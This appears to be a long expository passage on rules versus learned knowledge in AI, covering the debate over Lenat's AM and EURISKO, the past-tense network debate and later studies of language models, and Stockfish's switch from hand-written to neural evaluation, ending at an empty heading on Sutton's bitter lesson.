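Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna (1984) criticised AM and the way AI researchers reported their work. They argued that much of the field consisted of large, impressive programs whose theoretical content was unclear, and that others could not build on such work. AM was their example, because its techniques remained obscure despite its performance. In the introduction to their paper, which Partridge (1990) reprinted, they describe the general problem that readers take a program's success as evidence for the theory published with it, although the two may not match in detail.

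This matters because the AM thesis attributed the program's discoveries to heuristic search. If those discoveries depended heavily on code that the thesis did not describe, they are weaker evidence for the power of heuristics. Even how AM discovered the primes is uncertain. Johnson credits a rule about extreme cases, whereas Ken Haase of MIT, in *Discovery Systems* (1987), credits a rule about overlapping categories, which picked out factorisations into exactly two numbers.

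Lenat accepted much of the criticism. He conceded that his thesis had been sloppy in places and that the code had merged some of the 243 heuristics, which left about 150 rules, some of them very large. But he maintained that he had described the control structure accurately. He also said that a basic source of AM's power was writing and testing tiny programs in Lisp, the programming language he had used.

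Lenat and John Seely Brown answered the critique in the same issue of the journal with *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They moved the discussion from heuristics to representation, the form in which a program stores its concepts, and asked where the meaning of AM's discoveries "really resides".

Lenat had set out the main argument a year earlier in his paper on EURISKO. AM defined each concept by a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. In words, the test for a set of sets was:

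x is a set, and every member of x is a set.

To generalise the concept, AM could replace "set" with "list" throughout:

x is a list, and every member of x is a list.

The result is a sensible concept, a list of lists. AM only had to swap one word for another to produce it, which required no understanding of sets or lists. Lisp suits mathematics so well that many important concepts have short definitions in it, and a small change to one short definition often gives another useful one. Lenat concluded that AM had been searching through small Lisp programs rather than mathematical concepts, which made its success look "much more like a fluke".

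The same argument explains the decline. New concepts built on earlier ones, so their definitions grew from a couple of lines of code to half a page, and a single change to code that long seldom produces anything useful.

In Lenat's first attempts, each heuristic had one IF slot and one THEN slot, and either slot often held more than a page of code. AM's old methods of changing and combining code almost always turned a good heuristic of this kind into a useless or harmful one.

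Heuristics are also hard to modify when they do not state the reasons behind them, as an example about chemical spills in Lenat's paper on theory formation shows. Suppose an expert system has three rules, which recommend lime for spills of sulphuric, acetic and hydrochloric acid. If the lime runs out, a program might replace "lime" with "lye" in all three, since lye also neutralises acid. That works for acetic and hydrochloric acid. With sulphuric acid, however, lime also forms an insoluble compound that can settle out, and lye does not. The lime serves a different purpose in that rule, but the three rules look alike. MYCIN's critics had made a similar complaint about rules that leave out the underlying reasons.

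Lenat solved this by breaking up the long pieces of code. Many heuristics, for example, printed a message just before they finished. He moved this step from the THEN slots into its own slot, and did the same for many other kinds of test and action. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. Each slot was also meant for a particular kind of content, so a change there was more likely to make sense. The old methods began to produce good heuristics again. For about every seven new heuristics, EURISKO also introduced a new kind of slot.

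The explanation is plausible and fits both AM's decline and the change in EURISKO's results. Lenat admitted, though, that it was circular to explain the two programs with principles he had derived from them.

EURISKO's record outside Traveller also gives the explanation limited support. In mathematics, it considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and found 200 of them interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory, which is what AM had lacked. Lenat suggested that there was little left to find in elementary mathematics, or that he had organised the mathematical units too rigidly. EURISKO did better in the design of three-dimensional computer chips, where about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. This rate was still low, and was workable only because the program could test so many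 candidates. Two much later systems, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, use a language model to propose changes.

### Haase's closed cycle

Haase rebuilt much of AM and EURISKO before he designed his own discovery program, CYRANO. He came to think that short pieces of code were not enough. A discovery program combines its old concepts into new ones, which it then has to combine in turn. If its heuristics cannot work on the concepts they have produced, discovery stops.

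His main example is CANONIZE, the heuristic that took AM from sets to numbers. AM knew when two lists were equal and had worked out a weaker relation, having the same size. CANONIZE looked for a way to turn any two lists of the same size into equal lists. It did this by replacing every element with the letter T:

(cup, key, iron) → (T, T, T)

(red, green, blue) → (T, T, T)

Every list of three things becomes the same list of three Ts, which can stand for the number 3. Lenat called these lists "Numbers", and AM's work on arithmetic started from them.

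CANONIZE worked only once. Haase explains that it could recognise only a few fixed ways in which lists can differ, such as the order of their elements. Its product, a list of Ts, has no further structure of that sort, so the heuristic could do nothing more with it. He also argues that AM had a special kind of list rather than the full concept of a number, and that Lenat supplied the connection to "all collections of this size" when he chose the name.

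CYRANO's version of CANONIZE forms the class of all three-element lists instead. Haase expected it to then sort such classes into larger ones, for example by their remainder after division, which leads to a further branch of arithmetic. CYRANO had not reached that stage by 1987. Haase's explanation of why CANONIZE worked only once is convincing because it follows from how the heuristic operated. To support his broader claim that such breaks contributed significantly to AM's failure, he would have needed a program that avoided them and kept going.

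People also disagreed about whether Lenat had followed up properly on AM. Haase praised him for returning to its failure when most researchers moved on to something else. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes and failures. Both have a point, since Lenat did analyse AM and build a successor, but a new program changes many things at once. A more direct test would have been to remove groups of heuristics from AM and measure how many good concepts it still found.

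### Cyc

EURISKO had little general knowledge to draw on. Lenat noted that programs, unlike people, cannot compare a new pattern with a rich store of facts and images. He began Cyc in 1984 to supply such knowledge by hand. According to White_Flame (2023), in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, Lenat originally meant Cyc to assist EURISKO's discovery engine.

Cyc soon became Lenat's main project and remained so for the rest of his life. Over the decades, its staff entered millions of statements of common-sense knowledge that textbooks leave out because every reader has it, for instance that dead people do not buy things. They wrote the statements in formal logic so that the program could derive consequences from them. Lenat had hoped that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to acquire most of the rest by reading. Companies and government agencies used Cyc, but its staff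 kept writing knowledge by hand far longer than he had planned, so it did not remove the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

Language models later acquired a great deal of common-sense knowledge from text, without anyone writing it down as rules. In 2023, shortly before Lenat's death, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that these models still lacked reliable reasoning. The models' answers were plausible but not always correct, and users could not inspect how a model had reached them. Cyc could list each step of an argument and the origin of each statement in it. Lenat and Marcus proposed combining the two approaches.

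### The recovered source code

For four decades, outsiders could judge EURISKO only by Lenat's papers, which gave few technical details, and Lenat said he had kept no copy of the program. In November 2023, a programmer who uses the name White_Flame noticed that Lenat's thesis listed the names of AM's files. A search for them led to SAILDART, a public archive of old Stanford computer files, which contained AM, EURISKO and material on Traveller. Lenat's files there were password-protected until his death. Another programmer, seveno4, has since published *EURISKO*, which gives instructions for running the program on a modern version of its original software.

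Anyone can now read EURISKO's heuristics, watch them run, and compare the code with the published descriptions, a comparison Ritchie and Hanna wanted for AM. Neither White_Flame nor seveno4 reports reproducing the Traveller fleets, though. The code alone would not show how much the program contributed to the victory, because Lenat made regular corrections. A long run without them would at least show what EURISKO could design on its own.

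## The English past tense as a written rule and as a trained network

Lenat's heuristics remained readable even after EURISKO changed them. In the 1980s, the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland argued that a system could behave as if it followed a rule although no part of it stated one. They trained a network to produce the past tense of English verbs, which most linguists assumed people formed with a stored rule. The network started the first detailed argument about whether rules or trained weights better explain the same behaviour.

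### The rule and its exceptions

Most English verbs form their past tense with -ed, but about 180 irregular ones, such as "go", do something else. The explicit account covers both kinds with a list and a rule:

IF the verb is on the list of exceptions, THEN use the past tense stored there.

IF the verb is not on the list, THEN add "d" to its stem.

The "d" sounds different in "loved", "liked" and "hated" because of two general rules of English pronunciation. One inserts a vowel before the "d" if the stem (the verb without an ending) ends in "t" or "d", as in "hated". The other turns the "d" into a "t" after a voiceless consonant such as "k" or "p", as in "liked".

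The rule applies to any stem, so it also works for verbs a speaker has never heard. The psychologist Jean Berko tested this in 1958 by teaching children made-up words. A child who learns the verb "rick" and then says "ricked" cannot have memorised that form. Researchers now call such experiments wug tests, after another of Berko's words.

Children say "goed" and "comed", often after months of using "went" and "came" correctly. On the explicit-rule account, children first memorise past tenses one by one, then discover the rule and apply it too widely, and finally learn which verbs are exceptions.

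### Rumelhart and McClelland's network

Rumelhart and McClelland's *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986) describes a network that takes the sounds of a verb's stem as input and outputs the sounds of its past tense. A weight connects each of the network's 460 input units to each of its 460 output units, for a total of 211,600 weights.

A set of units that are on or off has no order, whereas the sounds in a word do. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore split each word into overlapping triples of sounds, with # for the edge of the word:

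cat → #ka, kat, at#

English has about 35 sounds by their count, which allows almost 43,000 triples, even without counting those that include a word edge. One unit for each triple would have required about two billion weights, so they let each unit stand for a type of triple instead. For example, one unit turned on for any stop consonant followed by a vowel and a nasal consonant, as in "came" and "pin". Each triple turned on 16 units. They also designed the encoding to turn on many units for similar triples, so that training on one word would affect the network's output for words that sounded like it.

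Each output unit added up the weights from the active input units and compared the total with a threshold. The higher the total was above the threshold, the more likely the unit was to come on. In training, the program compared every output unit with the correct past tense and made one of three adjustments:

- If the unit was right, nothing changed.
- If it was off and should have been on, the weights from all active input units rose by 1 and its threshold fell by 1.
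- If it was on and should have been off, those weights fell by 1 and its threshold rose by 1.

All weights started at zero. The network then went through the verbs in this order:

| Stage | Verbs | Regular verbs | Rounds of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The 10 most frequent | 2 (20%) | 10 |
| Second | The same 10 and 410 less frequent ones | 336 (80%) | 190 |
| Test | 86 rarer ones, all new to the network | 72 (84%) | None |

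By the end of the second stage, the network made almost no errors on the 420 training verbs. On the 86 new verbs, it set more than 90% of the output units correctly. But random guessing would get half the units right, and an error rate of 10% still leaves 46 wrong units per verb.

It is more informative to ask which words the output amounted to. Rumelhart and McClelland used a second program to assemble words from the active output units and give each word a strength between 0 and 1. They counted every word with a strength of at least 0.2. The new regular verbs came out as follows:

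| Words that reached 0.2 | Number of verbs |
|---|---|
| Only the correct past tense | 48 |
| The correct past tense and at least one wrong word | 12 |
| Only wrong words | 6 |
| None | 6 |

The network had also learned some irregular patterns. It gave both "wept" and "weeped" for "weep", and both "clung" and "clinged" for "cling", though it also produced "catched" and "digged".

### How the network came to say "goed"

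The network's performance on the most frequent irregular verbs fell sharply at the start of the second stage. For about 20 rounds, forms such as "goed" were stronger than the correct ones, before the correct forms gradually recovered. Children's performance follows a similar U-shaped curve.

Rumelhart and McClelland explained the dip with a much smaller network of eight input and eight output units. Every input pattern consists of one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The regular output keeps the first two numbers and swaps 7 and 8, so 2 4 7 becomes 2 4 8. The one exception is 1 4 7, which stays unchanged.

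They first trained this network on the exception and one regular pattern. After 20 rounds, it set each output unit correctly nearly 90% of the time, since weights that fit two unrelated examples are easy to find. Then they trained it on all 18 patterns. The 17 regular ones require the swap, and their corrections outweighed the exception's. After ten rounds, the network wrongly turned 1 4 7 into 1 4 8, and after 40 it still did so more than half the time. Once the network made few mistakes on the regular patterns, most corrections came from the exception, and these gradually adjusted the weights from units 1 and 4. After 500 rounds, the network nearly always got all 18 right.

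The network produces "goed" in the same way. Many regular verbs share some sound features with "go", and each of them strengthens the weights from those features to the output units for a final "d". Until the network has had enough corrections on "go", these weights affect the output more than the ones for "went". No unit represents the word "go" or the rule about -ed. Rumelhart and McClelland compared the result to a honeycomb, whose regular pattern arises because balls of wax press against one another.

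The network also matched some finer details of children's speech. Young children mostly say "goed", and forms like "wented" become more common later, as they did in the network. Like children, the network tended to leave a verb unchanged if it already ended in t or d.

### Pinker and Prince's objections

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince replied in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), a paper of more than a hundred pages. They praised the network for making precise predictions, but argued that it modelled both English and children incorrectly.

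They first criticised the encoding. The Australian language Oykangand has the words "albal" (straight) and "albalbal" (ramrod straight), which contain exactly the same triples, so the network could not tell them apart. "Slit" and "silt" have no triples in common, although they sound alike and such changes of order are common in the history of languages, as when "brid" became "bird".

The network could also learn rules that no human language has. It could learn to reverse a word, so that "pit" becomes "tip", as easily as to leave the word unchanged, because both require only one strong weight from each input unit. A theory of how people learn language should explain why they never use such a rule.

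Another objection was that the network learned the three sounds of -ed only as a fact about the past tense. English uses the same pattern elsewhere. In plurals, for example, "hawks" ends in an s sound, "dogs" in a z sound, and "hoses" has an extra vowel. Pinker and Prince counted about ten such cases. The explicit account needs the pronunciation rules only once, whereas separate networks would have to relearn the pattern for each kind of ending.

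Words that sound the same posed a more basic problem. The past tense of "ring" is "rang" and that of "wring" is "wrung", but the network received only sounds, so it had to treat them as one verb. Adding the verb's meaning would not be enough. "Come" and "go" have dozens of meanings and keep their irregular past tenses in all of them. But a baseball player who hits a fly ball that someone catches "flied out", not "flew out", because this verb comes from the noun "fly". For the same reason, an army "ringed" a city with artillery. Speakers apparently treat verbs made from nouns as regular, even when they sound like irregular ones.

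The network's answers for new verbs looked worse in Pinker and Prince's analysis. They counted 24 of the 72 regular verbs as failures, because the network had not given the correct form as its only answer. It gave no answer at all for "jump", "pump", "soak", "warm", "trail" and "glare". Other answers were odd:

| Verb | Network's answer |
|---|---|
| mail | membled |
| tour | toureder |
| squat | squakt |
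| type | typeded |

This count is somewhat harsh, since "mailed" and "toured" also reached the threshold. Still, an adult doesn't hesitate over the past tense of "jump". Pinker and Prince attributed the failures to the network's lack of a variable, a symbol that can stand for any stem whatever its sounds. The explicit rule adds "d" to the stem. The network could only link particular sounds to other sounds, so a new verb with an unfamiliar combination of sounds might not activate any output strongly enough to reach the threshold.

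Pinker and Prince's last major objection concerned the U-shaped curve. The network's errors began exactly when Rumelhart and McClelland raised the share of regular verbs in its training from 20% to 80%. They had defended this schedule by arguing that children learn the most frequent verbs first and then acquire many new ones quickly, although they admitted that it exaggerated the change. Pinker and Prince checked the vocabularies of four children and found that about half the verbs were regular at every stage, with no jump before the errors began. A child called Eve heard irregular verbs three times as often as regular ones while she was making such errors, whereas the network's second training stage presented four regular verbs for every irregular one.

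Plurals support Pinker and Prince's case. Most common English nouns are regular, so children never go through a stage where irregular plurals dominate. Yet a boy called Adam said "feet" nine times in the recordings before he first said "foots". They suggested that past-tense errors begin when a child realises that two words are the present and past of the same verb.

### Rules that a program learns from examples

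Pinker and Prince also showed that a program with explicit rules could produce such errors. They sketched one that proposes a narrow rule for each verb it encounters and merges rules that make the same change:

1. "Tip" and "tipped" suggest adding t after p.
2. "Walk" and "walked" suggest adding t after k. The program merges the two rules into one that adds t after any voiceless stop, a group that includes p and k.
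3. "Pace" and "paced" extend the rule to all voiceless consonants.

Each new example that fits a rule makes the rule stronger. "Speak" and "spoke" produce a rule too, but few other verbs support it, so the regular rule may eventually become strong enough to give "speaked". The U-shaped curve therefore does not show whether a child has rules or only something like trained weights.

The rules in this sketch are explicit knowledge, like MYCIN's, but nobody would have to write them because they come from examples, as the network's weights do.

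### Which objections apply to networks in general

Several of these faults are specific to the 1986 model. Another network could encode sounds differently, learn verbs in a more realistic order, or receive information about whether a verb comes from a noun. Pinker and Prince accepted part of this point. In their reply to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, they denied ever claiming that such networks could not in principle learn the past tense rule; they wanted to know which theory was true of people.

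The objection about variables applies to any network that learns links between particular features, because it may fail on new combinations of them. More layers might let training find weights that treat all stems alike, but Pinker and Prince would then say that the network implements the rule and is not an alternative to it. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the dispute hard to settle by performance alone, because either side could cite a network that handled every new verb correctly as evidence for its view.

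Prasada and Pinker (1993) noted in *Generalisation of Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns* that irregular verbs come in families such as "sing", "ring" and "drink", and that children sometimes extend the pattern and say "brang" for "brought". A plain list of exceptions would not lead anyone to do that. The memory for exceptions must use similarity, as Rumelhart and McClelland's network did, so the main disagreement was about regular verbs.

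McClelland and Patterson (2002) argued that networks account for even regular verbs better than rules do. Children acquire the regular past tense gradually, and a verb's sound and meaning affect how people inflect it. Neither would be expected if a rule suddenly became available and applied equally to every stem. However, the gradual learning is weak evidence against the account Pinker and Prince sketched, because its rules also gain strength gradually. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) looked back on the debate after 25 years and found it unclear which side had won.

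### Later networks and made-up verbs

In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell (2018) returned to the problem with an encoder-decoder network. The encoder reads a verb one sound at a time and builds a numerical summary, from which the decoder produces the past tense one sound at a time. The order of the sounds is part of the input, so the network doesn't need triples. Kirov and Cotterell concluded that such networks avoid most of the 1988 criticisms without simplifying the task.

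They also reported that their network's answers for made-up verbs resembled people's. In *Are We There Yet?* (2019), Maria Corkery and colleagues found weak evidence for this claim. When they trained the same kind of network several times from different random weights, its agreement with people varied considerably. Even the combined answers from many runs matched people's less well than those of an older program by the linguists Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes, which learns explicit rules by comparing verbs and merging what they share, much as Pinker and Prince had sketched.

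The two studies measure different things. A network can learn the past tense of real verbs very well and still differ from people on new ones, where several answers are possible. English speakers might accept both "splinged" and "splung" as the past tense of "spling". A good model of people should reproduce how strongly they prefer each answer, which is harder than giving an acceptable answer.

### Rule or analogy in language models

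The success of trained networks on familiar verbs shows that behaviour can fit a rule without coming from a stored rule. New verbs can reveal more about what a network has learned, but only if a rule and the alternatives predict different past tenses for them. The main alternative is analogy, treating a new verb like the stored verbs it most resembles.

In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025), Hofmann and colleagues looked for such words among nouns formed from adjectives. They examined GPT-J, an open language model from 2021. Some adjectives follow a regular pattern. Those ending in -able take -ity, as in "availability", and those ending in -ish take -ness, as in "selfishness". Adjectives ending in -ive and -ous can take either, as "sensitivity" and "effectiveness" show.

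The researchers fitted two simpler models to the adjectives and nouns in GPT-J's training text. One formed rules, and the other, an analogical model, compared each new adjective with stored words. They then gave all three models made-up adjectives. The two simpler models predicted GPT-J's choices equally well for the regular types of adjective, but the analogical model did much better for the variable types. The frequency of individual words also affected GPT-J's preferences, even among regular forms, which a single rule for the whole class would not predict.

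This is good evidence against simple rules of that kind in GPT-J. It is less conclusive about how the model works, because two systems can make similar choices by different methods. Newer models may also generalise differently.

Several recent studies have extended these tests to other languages. *Community Size Rather than Grammatical Complexity Better Predicts Large Language Model Accuracy* (2025) compared language models with native speakers on the plurals of made-up nouns, 30 each in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. A language's number of speakers predicted the models' accuracy better than its grammatical complexity did. Widely spoken languages usually supply more training text, so this result suggests that the models depend heavily on examples. The test does not show whether they used rules or analogy, though, because the researchers made each noun by changing the first consonant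 of a real one, and a model could often get the plural right by copying that word's ending.

Irregular patterns are a harder test. The Spanish verb "poner", to put, has a g in "pongo" (I put) and in the subjunctive forms "ponga" and "pongas", but not in "pones" (you put). *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) tested whether transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, could learn this pattern. Each network received two forms of a verb and had to produce a third. The researchers also tested the networks on 15 made-up verbs for which 107 Spanish speakers had supplied missing forms in an earlier experiment. The networks learned the pattern from real verbs, but none extended it to the made-up ones as people did.

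All these studies infer what a network has learned from its answers. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) also examined the numbers inside a language model to study how it chooses between "a" and "an". The choice depends on whether the next word starts with a vowel sound, and the researchers found that a single direction in the model's numerical representations of words captures this difference. They noted that this alone does not show that the model uses the information, since it could have memorised the right article for each familiar word.

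## Chess engines with hand-written and learned evaluation

The models in the past-tense debate differed in many ways at once, so it was hard to tell why one did better than another. Chess allows a closer comparison. A chess engine is a program that chooses moves. It searches through possible continuations and uses an evaluation function to score positions without searching further. In 2020, the developers of Stockfish, a free engine that volunteers maintain, replaced its hand-written evaluation function with a trained network, kept the search, and measured the difference over 100,000 games.

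### Why a search needs an evaluation

Suppose White can play move A or move B, and Black has two replies to each. The evaluation function scores the four resulting positions in pawns, from White's point of view:

| White's move | Score after one reply | Score after the other | Worst case for White |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | +3.0 | +0.5 |
| B | +1.0 | +2.0 | +1.0 |

White should play B, because Black will choose whichever reply is worse for White. This reasoning is called minimax, and an engine applies it many moves deep. If the engine examines B first and then finds the reply to A worth 0.5, it can skip A's other reply, because A is already worse than B. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the result. Lombardo (2024), in *Feature set analysis for chess NNUE networks*, notes that it lets an engine search twice as deep for the same effort if the engine always examines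 the best moves first.

Even then, engines cannot search to the end of the game from most positions, so they have to stop earlier and rely on the evaluation function to score the positions they reach.

### A hand-written evaluation

Take a position with these pieces:

- White: king g1, queen d2, rook e1, knight f3, pawns a3, b2, f2, g2, h2
- Black: king g8, queen c7, rook f8, bishop e6, pawns a7, b7, c6, f6, f7, h7

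Black has an extra pawn, but the pawn that used to shelter the king from g7 is now on f6. For each feature, a simple evaluation function subtracts Black's count from White's and multiplies the difference by a coefficient. The queens and rooks cancel out. The coefficients below are illustrative, in hundredths of a pawn.

| Feature | Coefficient | White | Black | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
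| Pawns | 100 | 5 | 6 | −100 |
| Knights | 320 | 1 | 0 | +320 |
| Bishops | 330 | 0 | 1 | −330 |
| Doubled pawns (two on one file) | −15 | 0 | 1 | +15 |
| Isolated pawns (no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file) | −10 | 0 | 3 | +30 |
| Gap in the pawns in front of the king | −60 | 0 | 1 | +60 |
| Rook on a file without pawns | 25 | 1 | 0 | +25 |
| Total | | | | +20 |

White is ahead by a fifth of a pawn despite having one pawn fewer. Anyone can see why and change a coefficient that seems wrong.

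The sum can also be misleading. If the players exchange queens, Black's exposed king is in much less danger. Without the 60 points for the exposed king, the total is −40, and Black is ahead. To account for this, Stockfish's programmers gave most features two coefficients, one for the middlegame and one for the endgame, and blended them according to how many pieces were left.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a much larger function of this kind. It recognised about 8,000 features, up from roughly 6,400 the year before. A fast part of its chess chip calculated the most important terms in a single clock cycle. A slower part scanned the board one column at a time to assess features such as king safety and pawn structure, and ran only when the quick estimate was not good enough. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built the machine, listed this complex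 evaluation function among the reasons for its success, along with its search and a database of grandmaster games.

Deep Blue's builders set most of the coefficients in its evaluation function by hand. Stockfish's developers had a better method, Fishtest, which uses volunteers' computers to play thousands of games between two versions of the engine. They kept a new term or coefficient if the version with it won more games. The coefficients in Stockfish's "hand-written" evaluation therefore came partly from experiment, although people decided which features of a position to count.

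### Stockfish's small network

In 2018 Yu Nasu introduced a different kind of evaluation, called NNUE for "efficiently updatable neural network", for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Hisayori Noda, another Japanese programmer, built it into Stockfish in 2019. Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish NNUE* describes the network that Stockfish adopted in 2020.

Each input represents a king's square together with the type, colour and square of one other piece. For example, one input is 1 if the white king is on g1 and a white knight is on f3, and 0 otherwise. There are 64 squares for the king, 64 for the other piece and ten kinds of other piece, not counting kings. With one spare input per king square, left over from shogi, that makes 64 × 641 = 41,024 inputs for the white king and as many for the black one.

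The network processes them in four steps:

1. For each king, it adds up the weights from the active inputs, which gives 256 numbers.
2. It joins the two sets into a list of 512, with the numbers for the side to move first.
3. It reduces these to 32 numbers and then to another 32.
4. It combines the last 32 into a single score.

After the early steps, the program replaces negative values with 0 and limits large ones to a maximum.

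The first step has about 10.5 million weights, and the later steps have only 17,440. If the program multiplied every input by its weights, the first step would take about 21 million multiplications. But the position above has only 17 pieces besides the kings, so all but 17 inputs per king are 0. The program can ignore the zeros and add up 17 × 256 weights for each king, or 8,704 in total.

Most moves change only a few inputs. If the knight goes from f3 to g5, the program subtracts the 256 weights for "white king g1, knight f3" and adds those for "white king g1, knight g5". It does the same for the black king, so the update takes 1,024 additions and subtractions. A king move takes more work because it changes every input for that king, so the program has to rebuild that set of 256 numbers. This design suits a search that repeatedly makes and takes back moves, and it works on an ordinary processor.

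Each of the network's inputs includes a king's square, so training can give a pawn on f6 a different effect when the black king is on g8 than when it is on c8, even though the network has no separate term for an exposed king. In a hand-written evaluation, a programmer would have had to add another condition for this.

### Where the training scores came from

According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the developers trained the network on millions of positions that an engine had scored by searching to a moderate depth. At first this engine was Stockfish itself, which used the hand-written function to score the positions at the end of its search. The network therefore learned some of the hand-written function's knowledge from the training examples, though nobody copied its rules into the network.

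The network could also improve on the hand-written evaluation. Suppose a knight is about to attack a king and a rook at once and win the rook. The hand-written function might score the position as equal, because the rook is still on the board. A search of a few moves finds the loss and gives a score of about five pawns, and training then adjusts the network so that its own score, computed without any search, is closer to that one. But if the search and the hand-written function both give the wrong score for a type of position, the network will learn the error.

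For version 14, Stockfish's developers changed the source of the scores, combining billions of positions scored by their own engine with billions scored by Leela Chess Zero. Leela is a volunteer project modelled on AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that started with only the rules of the game and trained on games against itself. Leela's network had learned in the same way, so its scores were not based on Stockfish's old rules.

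Such training needs many more examples than a person needs to write a rule about doubled pawns. Lombardo found that a few hundred million positions were too few for his own networks, so he switched to data from the first training stage for Stockfish 16.1, which contained 48.4 billion samples.

### The gain on adoption

Stockfish adopted the network on 6 August 2020. The version with the network played 60,000 fast games on one processor thread against the version with the hand-written evaluation, winning 24,193, losing 8,543 and drawing the rest. That is a score of 63%, or a lead of about 93 points on the Elo scale, which converts results into rating differences. In a further 40,000 games with more time and eight threads, the lead was 89 points.

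The network roughly halved the number of positions that Stockfish could search per second. Both versions had the same amount of time, so the gain already accounts for this slowdown. The developers had tuned the search for the old evaluation over many years, which probably put the network at a disadvantage.

Stockfish's developers soon combined the network with the hand-written function. The network scored positions where the sides had similar material, and the faster hand-written function scored lopsided ones. This added about 20 Elo points. Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that Stockfish 12, released in September, was about 130 points stronger than version 11.

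Later comparisons show a larger gap between the two evaluations. *SF wiki exploration* quotes the project's documentation, which puts the hand-written function about 250 points behind. A forum thread, *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE* (2025), gives a difference of nearly 300 for Stockfish 16. Jörg Oster objected in the thread that the developers had since adapted the search to the network, and that these changes may not suit the old evaluation. The August 2020 test is therefore better evidence of the effect of changing the evaluation alone.

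### The removal of the old code

Stockfish's developers removed the hand-written evaluation on 11 July 2023, according to *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (Soszynski, 2023). The project's documentation gives August, but Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023) records a clean-up on 13 July that followed the removal. The old function made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces the developers' explanation that they had hoped to get new network inputs or search ideas from the code, but had not. Removing the function weakened Stockfish by about two Elo points. Stockfish 16.1 was the first official release without it.

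In the thread that Soszynski started, a programmer with the username amchess objected that the old function had terms that chess players knew from strategy books. Users could switch some of them off to create a weaker opponent with human-like gaps in its knowledge, or compare the function's evaluation with the network's to learn something about chess. The network had no such terms to switch off. His objection concerns what people want from an engine besides playing strength, which is all that the two Elo points measure.

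Stockfish 19 appeared on 5 September 2026, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026). Its release announcement claims a gain of up to 44 points over version 18. The engine's network trained on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a strong Leela network. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish has also won its 19th title in the Top Chess Engine Championship.

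### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

Hand-written evaluation terms may still describe part of what a learned player computes. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues tested whether AlphaZero's network, which had never seen a human game, contained human concepts. Many of these concepts came from the hand-written evaluation of Stockfish 8, which scored features such as king safety and threats.

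"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" used linear probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. A probe multiplies each number in one layer of a network by a weight and adds up the results to predict something, such as Stockfish's score for king safety. The study fitted probes to many layers at many stages of training and tested them on new positions. The probes could predict many of the concepts, usually much better from a trained network than from an untrained one. As training went on, the piece values implied by AlphaZero's evaluations also moved towards those in chess books. Material mattered early in training, while subtler concepts such as king safety became important later.

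As in the study of "a" and "an", finding information in a network does not show that the network uses it. Researchers can also probe only for concepts that people have already named, such as king safety.

Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero had learned in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They compared positions from lines of play that AlphaZero chose with positions from lines it rejected, and searched for directions in the network's internal numbers that separated the two. They kept a direction only if a weaker version of the network could learn from examples of it and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

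Four top grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles of the same kinds. All four did better on the new ones. This suggests that people can learn something from the network without a written rule. But four players are too few to show how much of the improvement came from the concepts rather than from practice with this sort of puzzle.

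### Play without search

AlphaZero and Leela also search when they play, but a network can choose a move without searching. Anian Ruoss and colleagues, in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), trained a transformer with 270 million weights on ten million games. Stockfish 16 had estimated the winning chances of the available moves, producing about 15 billion estimates. The network learned to predict these estimates and played the move with the highest prediction. It reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster strength, but remained weaker than Stockfish.

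None of the programs searched during their games, but every score they trained on came from a search, so much of the work happened before the games began.

Such a network might rely on a bag of heuristics, many narrow rules that together usually pick a good move. It might also have learned to work out continuations internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), by Erik Jenner and colleagues, tested this possibility on the part of Leela that suggests moves, without its external search. The test used puzzles that have one best line and are hard to solve without considering future moves.

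The researchers mainly used activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version with a different solution. Then they copied the internal numbers for one square from the altered run into the original one and measured how much less likely the right move became. The effect was unusually large for squares that a piece would move to later in the solution. They also found a connection inside the network that carried information between such squares, and blocking it made the right move less likely. A separate probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

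These interventions are stronger evidence than McGrath's probes, because they changed the network's answers. But the researchers chose puzzles that favour look-ahead, so the results do not show how often the network uses it in ordinary positions. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network's look-ahead varied greatly with the position. In some cases the network processed information about the board up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play.

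Look-ahead does not guarantee the right move either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies Jenner's tests to puzzles where the network abandons a correct solution that had emerged in an earlier layer. It concludes that look-ahead still operates in these puzzles, but learned preferences for other moves override it. An adequate description of this network would have to include both heuristics and search.

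### Sutton's bitter lesson

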